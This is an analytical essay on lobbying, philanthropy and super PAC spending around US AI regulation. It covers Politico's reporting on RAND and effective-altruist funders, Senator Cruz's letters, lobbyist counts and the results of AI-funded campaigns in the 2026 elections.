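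The letter was about more than RAND. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), which does not mention RAND, the members complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They worried that money would go to evaluations not proven valid, or to work that outsiders could not scrutinize because of corporate secrecy. They asked for a briefing on how NIST would award grants. These objections concern the quality of the research and would apply whoever paid for it.

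Cruz's letters show Politico's influence more clearly because their footnotes cite its stories. His 1 July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cites four Politico stories, including two by Alex Thompson on Eric Schmidt's funding of government jobs. Cruz relied on the New York Post for the claim that Dustin Moskovitz was paying for AI staff at the National Security Council and two departments.

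The letter pointed to a gap in the records, because agencies did not have to report their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to the Office of Personnel Management. The foundation had asked Congress to help support 1,630 positions under the Act, but its budget request did not specify which organisations would supply the people or which projects they would join. Cruz asked for each person's title, office and duties, and a copy of any written agreement. Axios, which obtained the letters, described his inquiry as the latest of several official complaints about the law's lack of transparency.

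Cruz's conclusion was much less well supported. He wrote that, in effect, "large AI technology companies" were shaping Biden's policy from the inside. But the two funders he had just described were Schmidt, who no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz, whose grantmaker supported rules that many AI companies opposed. Cruz also named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but past employment is weaker evidence of a conflict than a current salary.

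The letter to RAND followed on 13 September 2024. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), Cruz wrote it and made five requests, the first for a detailed explanation of RAND's role in the order. Cruz noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, and that Tasha McCauley, who had left OpenAI's board the previous November, was an adjunct scientist at RAND. He also called Matheny a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but that was probably out of date, since VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023.

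Cruz also made a more serious error when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company owned or ran it, and Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI rather than the other way around.

Much of the letter was about censorship. Cruz argued that Biden's officials had pressed social media companies to remove lawful opinions and now wanted to control AI in the same way. He cited federal contract records, Fox News reports and RAND's papers on misinformation. He relied on the Politico story for evidence of who drafted the order, but used it to make a different accusation.

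### From RAND to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* cited Politico on RAND's growing ties to a movement promoting "AI doom narratives" and said that RAND had "heavily shaped" the order. DailyAI credited RAND with helping to draft "the final documents". This is a stronger claim than the one Cruz attributed to Politico, because someone who drafts text for officials doesn't necessarily control the version the president signs.

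In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. Sacks named some of the same people as Politico had, but Roytburg's account gives no sign that Sacks drew on Politico's reporting. Both could have started from the same public grant records.

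Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin among the donors. If her total of more than $1 billion includes Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute at the institute's own valuation, that one gift makes up a large part of it. The total also covers research on existential risk, so it does not measure spending on publicity.

As evidence of the campaign's effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The gap may have other causes, since the two countries differ in many ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise. If Adelstein is right, the campaign Sacks described has not persuaded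 the public of its main message. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both.

### The CSET documents

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published findings about CSET from government documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. CSET is the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. While working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to work on AI policy.

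These records are more direct than most of the evidence in the 2023 stories because they identify the official who made the appointment, the person he chose and the work he assigned. They also weaken one version of the conflict-of-interest charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for this appointment rather than Open Philanthropy.

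Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration to keep them. Anthropic's letter shows that the company supported the limits once they existed, which is weak evidence that it helped create them. The Examiner cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its funders dictated his views.

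Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

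## What lobbying and campaign filings showed about the industry's campaign

In early November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order, Hailey Fuchs and Bordelon reported in Politico that AI policy had become lucrative for Washington's lobbyists. Fuchs also discussed this in a Politico podcast episode, *K Street is taking AI lobbying to the bank* (2023), named after the street where many lobbying firms had their offices. Lobbyists were presenting themselves as AI experts who could guide companies through Congress and the administration. Public filings have to name lobbyists' clients but not the funders of fellowships, which makes the size of the lobbying business easier to estimate.

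### Counting the lobbyists

The best-known counts of AI lobbyists come from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House disclosure forms for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found 1,332 people lobbying on these subjects in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, a rise from 11 to 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Many lobbyists have several clients, so the researchers also counted each lobbyist-client pairing. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings in 2025.

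The counts are a poor measure of the campaign against strict rules. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than IBM (41) or the chipmaker Nvidia (28), and most of them probably weren't arguing about licences for frontier models. The search also misses lobbying reported in other terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres, and work before the federal energy regulator that never appears in lobbying reports.

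The number of AI lobbyists rose by 878 in 2023 and by 891 in 2024, so companies were hiring quickly well before Politico reported on a "new wave" in May 2024. An earlier Public Citizen report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, gave a slightly lower total for 2023 because it left out data centres, but it also found a steep rise that year.

### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

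In a story on 12 May 2024, Bordelon described a "loosely coordinated campaign" by IBM and Meta, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Their main message was that AI was much more a business opportunity than an existential danger. They also argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

The case against licensing also drew on the open models that IBM and Meta release, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Licensing would suit these models badly, because a developer cannot supervise what others do with a model after releasing it. The companies could therefore present their opposition to licences as a defence of smaller firms that build on free models. Deborah Raji, who was on the opposite side, had made a similar point about concentration.

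Whether AI regulation would help China depends on the details of the rule. A rule that delayed every American developer by a year would help foreign rivals, but a safety test that took a few weeks and applied to a handful of models might make little difference. The companies had a financial reason to emphasise the first kind of rule. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask which proposal they had in mind.

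Much of the work was talking to lawmakers and their staff. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists who offered to explain the technology from a corporate perspective. Sludge (2026) reported that academics told the Associated Press this approach gave the lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups. A congressional office without its own specialist cannot easily check what a company's expert tells it.

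### Whether lobbying changed lawmakers' minds

In its May story, Politico reported that the campaign had already "caused key lawmakers to back off some of their more worried rhetoric". Its main examples were the leaders of the House AI Task Force, California Democrat Ted Lieu and California Republican Jay Obernolte.

In 2023, Lieu said that frontier models left him "freaked out" and called for regulation to prevent several frightening outcomes. By May 2024, he was telling Politico that being scared was not enough to write a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". His tone had changed, but Politico had already quoted him as doubtful in late 2023. In June 2023, he had also co-sponsored a bill to create a 20-person commission to advise the government on AI. Microsoft and Google lobbied on the bill, according to Raw Story. A lawmaker who proposes a commission probably thinks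 Congress needs to learn more before it acts, which is consistent with Lieu's request for a specific harm in 2024.

The earlier date makes it harder to argue that a new wave of lobbyists in 2024 influenced Lieu, but companies were lobbying throughout 2023 and could have influenced him then.

Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" in an April interview, and said colleagues had become more realistic about AI and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". His remarks are good evidence that scepticism was spreading in the House, but weaker evidence that lobbying caused it, because the story included no earlier statement in which he had favoured licences or feared extinction. Todd Young, a Republican senator, offered Politico another explanation, that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned about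 the models. Some of that learning may have come from lobbyists.

ABC News reported that lawmakers and lobbyists called the campaign successful, pointing to the lack of movement on AI legislation. Lobbyists have a reason to take credit, since they sell influence to clients. Congress had also passed no general AI law before the campaign began, and it often fails to pass bills that face no such opposition. A stronger test would check whether members who met with the companies changed their statements afterward more than similar members who had no such meetings. The May story showed that the companies had access to lawmakers at about the same time as the mood shifted, but its wording implied more than that.

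### The super PACs of August 2025

Lobbying can only work on the people who hold office. In August 2025 the industry began preparing to influence who would hold it.

Politico first reported that Meta was starting a super PAC for California's state elections (Çelebi, 2025, *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules*). Meta planned to put tens of millions of dollars into the committee, which policy executive Brian Rice would lead. The committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), would support candidates of either party who opposed strict AI rules, such as the safety reporting proposed in state bill SB 53. Meta confirmed the plan and said that California's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation", according to *Meta to back pro-AI candidates in California* (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

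The Wall Street Journal first reported on Leading the Future, a larger network that planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* …, credited the Journal and listed backers including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. The network said it would oppose policies that held back innovation or helped China gain AI superiority. It wanted one national set of rules instead of a "patchwork" of state laws.

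Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to both. Fairshake raises a large fund, rewards friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few opponents. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Such losses may also give a super PAC influence over lawmakers it never targets, by making them more cautious. One of Leading the Future's two directors, Josh Vlasto, was also a Fairshake spokesman. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, which Transformer linked closely to the crypto campaign.

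The Trump administration shared most of these aims, but the network's bipartisan approach angered the White House. AlterNet's *'On the wrong side'*, citing MSNBC, reported that officials feared the approach would help Democrats win back Congress and disliked Vlasto's past work for Chuck Schumer. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that David Sacks later backed a separate group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

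A rival network, Public First, appeared some months after Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards and has opposed attempts to preempt state laws without a federal replacement. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) connected to Public First's committees (WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026) wrote in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. The gift can still help fund campaigns indirectly, because if it pays for the nonprofit's advocacy, more of the nonprofit's other money is free for elections. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, put Public First Action's income from undisclosed sources at $30 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave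 the network $1 million.

### What the $125 million included

Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its filings with the Federal Election Commission showed much less.

NOTUS (2026) reported that the $125 million covered the super PACs and affiliated nonprofits, which together had $70 million in cash at the end of the year. The total also included money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) used the commission's records, which listed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand.

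| | Announced by the network | In the federal filings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2025 | $125 million | $50.8 million | $74.2 million |
| Cash at the end of the year | $70 million | $49.6 million | $20.4 million |

The $20.4 million difference in cash was probably in the nonprofits, which don't file these reports with the commission. That leaves $53.8 million of the announced total unaccounted for. Some of it was promised money, and the nonprofits may have received and spent the rest before the new year. The public filings don't show how much falls into each category.

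Later filings suggest donors kept at least some of their promises. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025 and $25 million by November 2026. Even so, a newspaper that compared the announced $125 million with another committee's reported receipts would have made Leading the Future look more than twice as rich as its own filings did.

Meta's committees are a clearer example of unspent money. The unsigned tracker listed $45 million for its American Tech Excellence committee and $20 million for META California, but described both as dormant in June 2026. Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million in total, mostly through other committees active in Texas and Illinois. By comparison, Meta spent nearly $14 million on ordinary lobbying in the first six months of 2025, according to Issue One figures in Built In's *Meta Is Spending Millions to Bend America's AI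 Policy to Its Will*.

Filings can also be incomplete about spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Alex Bores

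In November 2025, the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. A spokesman for Leading the Future accused him of serving effective altruism, a movement that Sacks was accusing of turning Americans against AI.

The law also had wider support, which that charge doesn't explain. The legislature had passed the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after obtaining weaker reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the final version but continued to oppose Bores for having wanted stricter terms, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

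Attention from a $100 million opponent helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that he had been nowhere near the front of the race. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that by the primary on 23 June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gave a lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, but the safety side spent more by either count.

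Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours safety rules, told Axios that the industry's attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's explanation leaves out the roughly $15 million that Public First spent on Bores, which could account for much of the rise.

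Leading the Future had kept out a candidate it opposed, but the candidate who won supported the same law. This was a poor result if the group wanted a friendlier member for the district. The effort could still have been worthwhile if it made legislators elsewhere afraid to write similar bills, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported a counterexample from the same day. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate contest while openly attacking AI super PACs.

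### The midterms

White (2026) reported in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. More than a quarter of that was spent on Bores. After his primary the networks became cautious, and Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

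| Race | Main AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre super PAC | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
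| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The Colorado and Alabama figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the others come from Sataua. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans backed by Public First also lost in Florida and Alabama, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The Democrats' success probably explains more of these results than either network's position on AI.

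Voters did have strong views about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". But the dispute was over local building projects, so it is weak evidence of whether voters wanted licences for frontier models.

Fairshake's results also make the original model look less effective. Its spokesman advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

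### The complaint of unequal treatment

After the May 2024 story, some people sympathetic to AI safety complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange, perhaps sinister. The headlines give this complaint some support. Three of Politico's headlines about effective altruists and their grantees mentioned billionaires, and one called the safety groups "doomsayers". Politico's headlines had a "billionaire-backed network" taking over Washington in October 2023 and "lobbyists" gaining the upper hand in May 2024. Charles Koch, also a billionaire, appeared only in the body of the May 2024 story. Politico also published nothing about the lobbyists comparable to its December 2023 article on effective altruists' housing and relationships.

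The May story was harsher than its headline. It called the industry's effort a "new influence web" and blamed it for changing lawmakers' positions. That was a more direct claim of influence than Politico had been able to support for any Horizon fellow. The AAAS story of December 2023 had put "tech giants" in its headline and applied the same conflict-of-interest argument to company money. In 2025, Politico also published an exclusive on Meta's super PAC. Politico did investigate the industry, so the complaint about its tone is stronger than the complaint about its choice of subjects.

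It was also reasonable to treat the fellowships as more surprising than lobbying, because lawmakers know who is paying the lobbyists they meet, while the money behind a fellow was harder to trace. This justifies the attention Politico gave to the money, but hardly justifies the word "doomsayers".

The October headline may have misled readers in a way neither side wanted. Gizmodo later included Politico's story about a network of AI advisers in a list of the tech industry's attempts to influence regulation, confusing the grantmaker with the industry, as Fortune's newsletter had.
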